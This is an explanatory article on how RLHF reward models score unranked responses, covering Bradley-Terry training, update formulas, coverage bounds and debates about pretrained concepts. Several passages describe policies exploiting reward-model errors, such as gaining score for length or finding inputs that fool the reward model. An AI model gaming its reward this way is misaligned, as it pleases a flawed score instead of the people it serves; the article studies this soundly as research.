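# How reward models score responses no one has ranked, and what they take from the pretrained model

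## How a reward model is built from a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons and use it in place of people. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which predicts how much people would prefer that response. The policy is the language model that writes the responses and is trained to get higher rewards.

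Developers normally build a reward model for text by taking a language model that already predicts text well (the base model), replacing its output layer, and training it further on the comparisons, which number in the tens or hundreds of thousands. The finished reward model then scores an open-ended stream of new responses, almost none of which anyone has ranked. Whether those scores track human preference depends partly on the labels and partly on what the base model had already learned.

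### The recipe in order

The standard recipe took shape in two OpenAI papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied much the same steps to many kinds of instructions and produced InstructGPT.

The first step is pretraining, which uses no preference labels. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each next token. At each position, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden representation, and an output layer converts that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

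Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on examples of good responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with responses that their contractors had written. For the Reddit task, the examples were summaries that users had attached to their own posts. The fine-tuned model becomes the first version of the policy. Often it also becomes the base model for the reward model, so it helps to know whether a given reward model's base was fine-tuned or only pretrained.

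Next, labelers compare responses. A preference pair is a prompt, two responses to it and a label for the preferred one. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but switched to comparisons because two good labelers often used the scale differently and scores drifted as the policy changed.

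Then the developers turn the language model into a reward model. They remove the output layer, the one with a score for every token, and put in its place a linear layer with a single output, the scalar head. For a prompt x and a response y the reward is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the whole text, usually read at the last token, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The head is tiny. In the larger of the two main Reddit models, with 6.7 billion parameters, h has 4,096 entries, so the new weights make up less than a millionth of the network. They start at random values. Before the first label, then, the score is an arbitrary direction through a representation that language modeling has shaped, and training adjusts both the direction and the network beneath it.

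The training objective comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats the probability that people prefer response a to response b as a function of the difference in rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

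loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the preferred response a probability of σ(0.8), or 0.69, of being chosen, and the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave the wrong response, which is 0.31 when it ordered the pair correctly and 0.69 when it didn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

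This loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

Reward models overfit quickly. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the model overfit in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in as many as eight different pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example prevented this in the first pass, but a second pass still made the model worse on held-out comparisons. A network with billions of weights can easily memorize the rankings it trains on, so a low loss on those rankings is poor evidence of how well it scores other responses.

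There are two common ways to use the result. Best-of-n leaves the policy as it is: sample n responses, score them all, keep the highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each episode the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in these papers proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity that the policy maximizes is not the bare score but

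R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its start. The Reddit runs used a β of 0.05. At that setting, a response that the policy has made e^10 (about 22,000) times as probable as it was under π₀ costs half a point of reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and it keeps those outputs similar to the ones in the reward model's training data.

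### Why the unranked response is the normal case

The Reddit dataset has 64,832 comparisons, which cover at most 129,664 summaries. One PPO run lasted a million episodes, and the reward model scored a summary in each, or about fifteen summaries for every comparison in the dataset. In earlier experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 labeled samples for two million episodes, and they call the imbalance "massive".

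InstructGPT trained its reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, and trained each policy for only 256,000 episodes. Even so, practically all of the responses the reward model scored for each policy were missing from the rankings, because the policy writes new responses and two samples of any significant length almost never match word for word. InstructGPT also used one reward model to train policies of three different sizes.

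"Unranked" covers very different situations. In the mildest, the same policy answers the same sort of prompt again, and the new response differs from the ranked ones about as much as they differ from one another. Ordinary held-out test sets measure how well a reward model scores such responses. Ouyang and colleagues made their test a little stricter by splitting the data by customer, so that no customer supplied prompts for both training and testing.

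Scoring is harder when the prompts or responses differ from those the reward model was trained on. Under response shift, the prompts are similar but the responses come from another source or have another style, as when a reward model fitted to one model's summaries has to score summaries by a different model or a person. Under prompt shift, the subject changes. For example, about two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, but Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

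Responses from a policy trained against the reward model are new in a more troublesome way, because training favors high-scoring responses, and a response can score high either because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a policy far from its starting point would subject the reward model to "a large distributional shift". In their summarization runs, they kept collecting labels on the current policy's output and refitted the reward model nineteen times over the course of a run. Without such measures, or a strong enough KL penalty, the score can keep rising after people have begun to like the responses less. This can happen even when the reward model does well on new samples of a familiar kind.

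### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Coin tossing gets 50%. (Where labelers pick the best of four, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues, chance is 25%, and the figures do not compare directly.)

The highest accuracy a reward model could reach is less obvious, because people disagree. The labelers who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. In a cross-validation test, the reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers outside them. The closeness of 72.4% to 72.6% doesn't show that the reward models did as well as possible on the labelers they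 were trained on.

If a fraction p of labelers favor the more popular response in a pair, two labelers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A reward model that always sides with the majority matches a random label with probability p, which is higher unless p is one half or one. If every pair were equally contentious, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean a p of about 0.84, and a perfect reward model would reach 84% accuracy. If some pairs had a unanimous answer and the rest split labelers evenly, the best possible accuracy would equal the agreement rate, 72.6%. Real data must lie somewhere between these cases, so the InstructGPT reward models may have been anywhere from close to the limit to about eleven points short of it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. But they did predict a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

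The ceiling on accuracy also depends on the test set. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from a single RL-trained policy, which is a problem because further training of that policy relies on those distinctions. An accuracy of 70% might be excellent on one set of pairs and mediocre on another. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-n.

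### From Atari to InstructGPT

The reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 had no language model in them. People compared video clips, a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The reward model for the robots was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the one for Atari was a small image network that took in four frames at a time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, but 700 comparisons were enough for the simulated robots to come close to agents that trained on the true reward. A learned reward can therefore extend to behavior no one has labeled without a pretrained language model, at least when the true reward is a simple function of positions and speeds, which it is not for text.

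Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, reasoning that a reward model for text "needs to understand language". They added a randomly initialized linear layer to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For summarization they started from the pretrained model directly, but for the tasks of writing cheerful or vividly descriptive prose they first fine-tuned it on a corpus of books. They also tried to use a single network as both policy and reward model. This failed because training the reward model alongside the policy, which ran for millions of episodes, meant repeating the few labels so many times that the reward model overfitted.

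In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues started one stage later in training, building their reward models from the supervised summarizer. They trained three to ten copies with different random seeds and kept the best, because they had found that the data order and the initial values of the scalar head both affected the result.

The 2022 InstructGPT paper is inconsistent about where its reward model started. In the main text, it is the supervised model with its output layer removed. In the appendix, the final version starts from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public question-answering and language-understanding datasets, a choice made "mostly for historical reasons". Ouyang and colleagues add that starting from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model gave similar results. They give no figures, but this is an early hint that the base model's fine-tuning mattered little in their setting.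 The comparison doesn't test the effect of pretraining, since all three starting models were built on GPT-3.

### Other sources of reward

Developers now use other kinds of feedback alongside learned reward models. Where a program can check a response, as with a math problem that has a known answer or code that must pass tests, they can reward correctness directly, without a reward model. They can also have a general-purpose language model grade the responses. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe work that uses such grades directly in reinforcement learning. They also describe generative reward models, which are trained to express a judgment in words or tokens rather than through a scalar head. For reasoning tasks, some developers train reward models to score every step of a solution, but the survey reports, citing the Chinese developer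 DeepSeek, that in large-scale reinforcement learning the extra computation outweighed the benefit. Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no checkable answer, so a model has to judge those responses in place of a person. Zhong and colleagues note that developers also use reward models outside policy training, to choose data for fine-tuning and to pick among candidate responses once a system is in use.

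## Theory: how one ranked pair changes the score of an unranked response

Training can affect the score of an unranked response only through comparisons between other responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the effect of one such comparison in a simplified reward model. They did so in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, to help explain why explicit reward models, which have a scalar head, often rank new responses better than implicit reward models, which compute scores from a language model's own output probabilities.

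### The update rule

Razin and colleagues simplify the analysis by freezing the base model, so training changes only w, the weights of the scalar head, and leaves every hidden representation h unchanged. To justify this, they cite earlier work in which reward models with a frozen base performed competitively.

Take one preference pair and one step of gradient descent. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to w is −g(h_chosen − h_rejected), and the step moves w the opposite way:

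w_after = w_before + ηg(h_chosen − h_rejected)

Any other response has the score w · h_new + b, so its score changes by

Δr_new = ηg⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

The symbols mean the following:

- h_new is the hidden representation of a prompt with a response that may appear nowhere in the training data.
- h_chosen and h_rejected are the representations of the training prompt with the preferred response and with the other one.
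- η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
- g is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong response, σ(r_rejected − r_chosen).
- The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

The formula is exact for a step of any size because the score is linear in w. Since η and g are both positive, the change has the same sign as the inner product, which equals ⟨h_new, h_chosen⟩ − ⟨h_new, h_rejected⟩. The new response's score therefore rises if its representation has a larger inner product with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's, and falls if it has a smaller one.

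The formula depends on the words of a response only through h. Suppose the prompt asks what color blue and yellow paint make, and a labeler prefers "They make green" to "They make orange". The French answer "On obtient du vert" shares no word with either, but if the base model represents it close to the English answer with the same meaning, this one English comparison raises its score too.

A comparison changes the score of an unranked response only through the base model's representation of the responses. The same labels applied to two different base models can therefore change a new response's score by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. If the representation instead gave every response its own axis, with a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else, the inner product of any two different responses would be zero, and no comparison would change the score of a response outside it. This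 is the classical setting for ranking chess players or products from paired comparisons, where a player without any games has no rating. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that developers usually start from a large language model because such models "bake in the requisite semantic understanding".

After training, w equals its initial value plus a weighted sum of the differences h_chosen − h_rejected, with one term for each time training used a pair. A new response's final score is therefore its arbitrary starting score plus a weighted sum of how much more it resembles the chosen response than the rejected one in each comparison. A pair gets little weight when the reward model already orders it correctly by a wide margin, because g is then close to zero.

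The ranking of two new responses, a and b, depends on the gap between their scores, which one training step changes by ηg⟨h_a − h_b, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩. Anything that all responses to a prompt have in common cancels out.

### A worked example

Suppose the representation has three axes: correctness, flattery and length. The chosen answer is (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) and the rejected one is (−0.6, 0.2, 0.5), so they differ only in correctness, and their difference is (1.6, 0, 0). Let ηg be 0.1, which is far too large for real training but makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

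A correct answer in French is at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Its inner product with the difference is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, so its score rises by 0.144. The score of a wrong French answer at (−0.8, 0.1, 0.4) drops by 0.128, and the score of a purely flattering answer at (0, 2, 0) doesn't change.

Now suppose the chosen answer had also been the longer one, so that the difference was (1.6, 0, 1.0). The labeler may have cared only about correctness, but the update doesn't use the labeler's reason. It raises the score of any response whose features lie in the direction of the difference, so a response can gain score for being longer.

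| New response | Coordinates | Change if the ranked answers were equally long | Change if the chosen answer was also longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, French | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | +0.144 | +0.184 |
| Wrong, French | (−0.8, 0.1, 0.4) | −0.128 | −0.088 |
| Pure flattery | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Long and wrong | (−0.5, 0, 3) | −0.08 | +0.22 |

After the second kind of comparison, the long wrong answer gains more than the correct French one. It does so partly because its length coordinate is large: a property that the base model represents with big numbers gets a bigger push than one it represents faintly, whatever its importance to people. (Length is also among the shortcuts that researchers have found in real reward models.)

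Real representations have thousands of entries and no labeled axes, and there is no reason to expect any single entry to represent correctness. If a model does represent a property, it more likely does so as a direction spread over many entries, and the directions for different properties can overlap. The score of a purely flattering answer would then hardly ever change by exactly zero. We can compute every inner product in the formula for a real model, but we can't simply read off which property of the text produced it.

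### Where repeated steps lead

A single step says little about a finished reward model, so Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem about the end of training. Let w* be the shortest vector that satisfies

w* · (h_chosen − h_rejected) ≥ 1 for every training pair

The vector w* is the max-margin separator. Among all heads of the same length that order every training pair correctly, it has the direction that makes the smallest score gap as large as possible. The theorem assumes that the representations are frozen, that some head can order all the training pairs correctly, and that the learning rate is small enough. Gradient descent then drives the training loss to zero, and the direction of the head w approaches that of w* from any starting point. For any finite set of test pairs, after enough training the reward model correctly orders every pair that w* orders correctly, so its pairwise accuracy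 stays at least as high as that of w*.

Soudry and colleagues published this convergence result for logistic regression in 2018. Roughly, as the fit improves, g shrinks exponentially with the gap in each pair, so the pairs with the narrowest gaps eventually contribute most of the sum of updates. The theorem also requires single-token responses, but only the part of the proof about implicit reward models uses this condition. A scalar head scores one vector per response, however long the text.

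In the worked example, training on the confounded pair alone gives a w* along (1.6, 0, 1.0). That vector scores the long wrong answer at 0.62 and the correct French one at 0.52, so a reward model trained for long enough puts them in the wrong order, even though it ranks its training pair correctly. If the training set also includes the pair of equally long answers, the shortest vector that meets both requirements is (0.625, 0, 0), which ignores length, so adding this one comparison removes the shortcut, at least in the limit of long training.

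The guarantee is relative to w*, and whether w* ranks new responses as people would depends on the base model's representations. In a small experiment with paraphrased responses, Razin and colleagues found that the max-margin separator ordered all the pairs correctly with instruction-tuned base models and about 97% with base models that had only been pretrained. The theorem does not guarantee similar accuracy on harder material.

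Ordinary training also stops well short of the limit because reward models overfit so quickly, and the theorem does not specify how many steps are enough. It describes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately. The assumption that some head fits every label is doubtful for a frozen base model. On the larger Reddit model, the head would have one weight for about every sixteen comparisons, and a different labeler would have decided many of those comparisons the other way. If no head can fit the labels, the weights normally converge to finite values that minimize the loss, and the question is then how far those values are from the right ones.

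### Coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) answer that question for linear rewards in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that people's true reward is w_true · h, where the weights w_true are unknown and h is known and fixed, and that people choose between responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then analyze how close the fitted weights ŵ, which minimize the loss on n comparisons, are to w_true.

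The answer differs from one direction to another, and it depends on a matrix built from the ranked pairs:

Σ = (1/n) × the sum over all pairs of (h_chosen − h_rejected)(h_chosen − h_rejected)ᵀ

For a direction v of length one, vᵀΣv is the average squared difference between the two responses of a pair along v. It is large if the ranked pairs varied a lot in that direction and zero if they never did. With probability at least 1 − δ,

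√[(ŵ − w_true)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w_true)] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²]

Here d is the number of entries in h, B is an upper limit on the length of w_true, C is a constant, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps Σ + λI invertible. The factor γ depends on how large rewards can get. If L is the greatest length of h, the proof gives γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)), but the statement of the lemma has LB in place of 2LB.

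This becomes a statement about unranked responses in one more step, which Zhu and colleagues take in their proof for policies. Write E for the right-hand side of the bound and z = h_a − h_b for the difference between two new responses. The error in the predicted gap between them is at most

√[zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z] × E

The first factor measures coverage. If z points along an axis on which the ranked pairs had an average squared difference of s, and Σ has no cross terms between that axis and the others, the factor is the length of z divided by √(s + λ). Suppose correctness differs by one unit in every ranked pair, while flattery differs by one unit in only one pair in a hundred, unrelated to correctness. If λ is negligible, the error bound is ten times as wide for a difference in flattery as for an equal difference in correctness, and narrowing the flattery bound to match would take a hundred times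 as many comparisons.

If the ranked pairs don't vary at all along a direction (s = 0), more data of the same kind doesn't help there. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ to (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²n). The n in the coverage factor then cancels the n in E, and the bound stays at a constant times B times the length of z. The assumption that w_true is no longer than B already gives a bound of this form, so the comparisons haven't improved it.

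In the worked example, a million comparisons between equally long and equally flattering answers would fix the weight on correctness very precisely but leave the weights on length and flattery at the values the random initial head gave them. The flattering answer's unchanged score therefore doesn't mean that the reward model has learned to give flattery zero weight.

If all the pairs have the difference (1.6, 0, 1.0), the comparisons cover only that direction. The correct French answer minus the long wrong one is (1.4, 0.1, −2.6), a vector of length 2.95, of which only 0.19 lies along the covered direction. The reward model orders the two answers by that small component and by its initial weights. No fitting method can determine from such a dataset whether people like correct answers, long answers or some mixture of the two. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for policies. In the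 worst case, no method of choosing responses from the data can bring the shortfall in true reward below a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best responses.

The bound is a better guide to how the error varies than to how large it is. For the Reddit model, √(d/n) is about 0.25. If rewards can range from −2 to 2, 1/γ is about 57. The bound on the gap is then about 14 times an unspecified constant, even before multiplying by the coverage factor, although the true gap cannot exceed 4. Zhu and colleagues note that representations of meaningful text usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension than d, which would make the problem easier, but they don't measure that dimension.

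Their four-response example shows how having too little data about one axis can lead a reward model to rank the wrong response highest. Call the responses A (1, 1, 0), B (1, 0, 0), C (0, 0, 0) and D (0, 1, 0), and let the true weights be (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so D is best. All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, which differ only on the second axis. The remaining comparison, between B and C, is the only evidence about the first axis. C is better by a full point, but under the Bradley-Terry model a labeler still picks B about 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first axis is positive, A scores higher than D, and a policy that takes the highest-scoring response ends up with A or B, at least one point worse than D. Another million comparisons of A with B wouldn't change this. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal the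 error either, because a test set drawn in the same way would consist almost entirely of comparisons between A and B.

Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism fixes the problem in the example. The policy maximizes the predicted reward minus a penalty that grows with the coverage factor, and its shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They note that this may not be directly computable when the reward is a neural network, and they offer their analysis as a rationale for the KL penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used. The KL penalty is a loose substitute because it depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which needn't match how poorly the comparisons cover the directions it moved in. The same analysis suggests next collecting comparisons between responses whose difference the existing pairs cover worst.

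### Representations that move

Ordinary reward-model training changes both h and w, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the InstructGPT reward model doesn't fit their assumption.

For a small step the formula survives with an extra term:

Δr_new ≈ ηg[⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩ + ⟨k_new, k_chosen − k_rejected⟩]

where k is the gradient of a response's score with respect to all the weights below the head, a vector with billions of entries. The second term has the same form as the first, and the base model supplies k at the start of training just as it supplies h. But two responses with similar h can have different k, and k depends on the details of the architecture, so we lose the simple account in which similar representations get similar updates.

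Razin and colleagues reply that the original term remains, and that their predictions matched experiments in which they trained all the parameters. They conclude that the extra terms don't counteract the mechanism. Their evidence for this is empirical and comes from base models of up to 8 billion parameters. It supports the direction of the effect but doesn't limit how large the second term can be. Over a long training run, changes in h can also alter which responses count as similar.

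Other evidence on frozen representations is mixed. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from a linear head trained on captions and altered versions of them, on top of a frozen vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The signals the head picked up depended on the depth of the probe and, as the coverage argument would suggest, on the choice of training comparisons. Heads with similar benchmark scores could also be good at different things. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the reward model was a network of 32 units rather than a language model. In the baseline methods, frozen and trainable representations did about equally well with only 5 to 10 comparisons, and trainable ones did better with more. This is consistent with inherited similarity mattering most when labels are scarce, though such a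 small network is weak evidence about language models.

### Preferences that are not linear

The other assumption is that people's preferences are a weighted sum of the entries of h. Suppose people want a correct answer to be detailed and a wrong one to be short. A linear head can't express this with only the three axes of the example, because it gives length the same weight in every answer. It can if the base model also has a direction for "detailed and correct". Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on the base model, and a richer representation makes it more likely to hold. Training the whole network can also create such a direction, which is one reason to let h change.

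The head doesn't have to be linear either. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that computes the score by passing the last token's hidden representation through a small two-layer network. The update formula for h alone is not exact for that design.

Theorists mostly assume linear rewards for convenience. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) calls them a standard and tractable baseline, and proposes to handle other rewards by adding an error term for whatever the best linear fit misses. More comparisons don't shrink that term. In an appendix on nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues derive a bound with a term that depends on how sharply the score curves as the parameters change. More comparisons don't shrink this term either, and they leave open how to remove it. The theory is therefore weakest for nonlinear reward models,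 which are the kind developers train.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) drop the linear form in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that Bradley-Terry training minimizes the gap between people's choice probabilities and those an allowed score function can give, weighting each pair of responses by how often people compare it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, training recovers people's probabilities exactly wherever a single score can represent them, but only for the kinds of pairs people compare. The loss does not constrain the scores for other pairs, which depend instead on the limits set by the representation, the head and how training selects among the possible functions.

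They also work out the ideal score for when the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two sources, as when a developer generates good answers with one model and bad answers with another. The ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the preferred source and its probability under the rejected source. This score rewards any feature that is more common in the preferred source's text, including features that no one would give as a reason for preferring a response.

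## Arguments about which of the base model's concepts the labels select

A set of ranked pairs nearly always fits more than one explanation of people's rankings. The formulas above describe how a label affects the scores of new responses through the base model's representation, but not which explanation a real base model makes more likely. Some researchers think the intended explanation has an advantage because pretraining has already formed concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, so the labels only have to select them. Others make the stronger claim that a usable reward exists before the first label. The main objection is that a capable base model also represents what people *think* is honest or helpful, and the labels fit this at least as well.

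### Labels as pointers

John Wentworth begins *Alignment By Default* (2020) by arguing that a simulation could predict people well without any simple part of it corresponding to their values. Similarly, a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about its trees, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree". To use values as a target, we also need an embedding, his term for a rule that finds them inside the model, and good predictions alone don't supply one.

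Neural networks do seem to have simple embeddings for trees, often a single neuron or direction. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever about a tree makes a difference far away from it. A network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it needs such summaries. He thinks human values are probably part of the corresponding summary for "human", and gives about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of them. (He has since narrowed the claim: he is confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure about the values themselves.)

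Any set of human labels is only a proxy for what people value, but a model that starts from the pretrained network can fit the labels well by using the values it already represents. This requires labels accurate enough to point to those values but too noisy for the model to work out how the labelers produced them. Wentworth warns that no data may meet both conditions. He puts the chance of success at 10–20% if the simple embedding exists, and at about 10% overall. He worries most that people will keep whichever systems appear to work. His estimates are for an AI that pursues human values in general, which is much harder than ranking two summaries, so we can infer little from them about ordinary reward models.

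The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, is more hopeful. He offers five reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, and that the ability to judge therefore extends further:

- Reward models are often a small layer on top of a large model, and language models already judge ethical questions about as well as people do.
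- A judge that is unsure can assume the worst, whereas an agent has to explore.
- Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and much else seems to work the same way.
- People rarely fail because they mistake bad situations for good ones. More often they don't know what they want or can't get it.
- Young children know what they like long before they can bring it about.

Millidge adds that people discuss values constantly, so a model learns them "mostly for free" from ordinary text.

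The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a tiny scalar head can work only if the base model has already done most of the judging, and developers usually train the whole network anyway. The second describes a cautious reward model, but the standard kind outputs one number with no measure of confidence. A reward model also has to infer from labels which rules to apply, whereas a proof checker is given its rules. Millidge himself leaves open which values to instill, and he expects that a policy trained directly against a reward model could find inputs that fool it, especially if the policy is more powerful than the reward model.

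Millidge's title reverses a claim in *A central AI alignment problem*, that capabilities generalize better than alignment. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* supports the older view by arguing that neural networks favor simple solutions, which helps competence carry over to new situations more than it helps good aims do so. On this view, the main obstacle is that a model can understand perfectly well what its supervisors want and still act on something else. The two sides are therefore partly addressing different questions, since Millidge mostly defends the claim that models will understand our values. A reward model has no aims that could go wrong, but its head can still read off the wrong concept.

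If labels select among concepts learned in earlier training, changing that training should change which concepts they select. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results from a related experiment on policies, which added documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the final stages of training. The documents affected behavior on tests close to their content but made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. This is mild evidence against a strong version of the selection argument, though a reward model's scores could respond differently from a policy's behavior.

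### A reward in the next-token probabilities

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behavior to a reward that would explain it.

Let s be the text so far and a the next token. Assume that expert writers choose tokens with probabilities

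π_E(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

where the sum runs over all tokens a′, Q(s, a) measures how much reward will follow from writing a, and α sets how random the choices are. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. One established method finds Q by maximizing the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the tokens the experts wrote, where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α).
2. Each term equals α times the log-probability of the expert's token, so this is the same objective as next-token prediction. A trained language model's logits, the raw scores from its output layer, are therefore a solution for Q.
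3. The reward for one token is its Q minus the value of the text that results: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is s with a added. This equals α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).
4. Over a whole response, the V terms cancel except the first, which leaves R(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x).

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) separately proves the equivalence for supervised fine-tuning. The proof is sound, but its result is modest. Because V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, this reward ranks responses by the probability the language model assigns to them.

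Whether that ranking is good depends on the opening assumption that writers choose as the formula describes. That assumption makes better responses exponentially more common, so it builds in the link between probability and quality. Suppose the model finds "They make green" 100 times as probable as "Blue and yellow combine to yield green". With α = 1, the rewards differ by log 100, or about 4.6, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the first wording 99% of the time, although both answers are correct. The ideal score that Pukdee and colleagues derived avoids this particular problem, because a phrasing that is equally common in preferred and rejected responses cancels out.

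Li and colleagues also prove that the preference probabilities computed from their reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest gap, over every token in every context, between the language model's log-probability and the expert's. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for a response of 200 tokens with α = 1, the bound is informative only if the model matches the expert's probability for every token to within about 1%. A second theorem shows that after reinforcement learning on this reward, the upper limit on the policy's shortfall grows with H, while the limit for the original model grows with H². A smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the trained policy is better, however. Without a penalty, such training pushes the policy toward the single most probable response to each prompt.

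The reported results look better than the theory would predict. On RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs in chat, math, code and safety, the method averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of the four explicitly trained models. It scored much higher on chat, 84.7% to 69.5%, but lower on the other three subjects. On the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Reinforcement learning with this reward also raised a math model's average on five benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%.

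Two features of the tests make these figures poor evidence for the claim about pretraining. First, the preference tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning often includes training on preferences, and where it does, the logits no longer come from next-token prediction alone. Second, Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that earlier tokens influence what follows. In the math training, about 95% of the weight fell on the first 60 tokens of responses that could run to 1,024, so the reward hardly depended on how a long solution ended. Unequal weights also prevent the V terms from canceling. Next-token training doesn't determine these terms, because adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits are therefore only one of many solutions for Q, although *LC-ERD* (2026), which reuses the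 derivation, treats the two as identical.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues complicates the idea that the model contains a single reward. They gave the model different system prompts and tested it on preferences from different fields. With a prompt for academic work, it matched 76.9% of the academic preferences, but with a prompt for literature and art, it matched only 32.0% of them. The same weights can produce rankings that largely contradict each other, so someone still has to choose which ranking to use.

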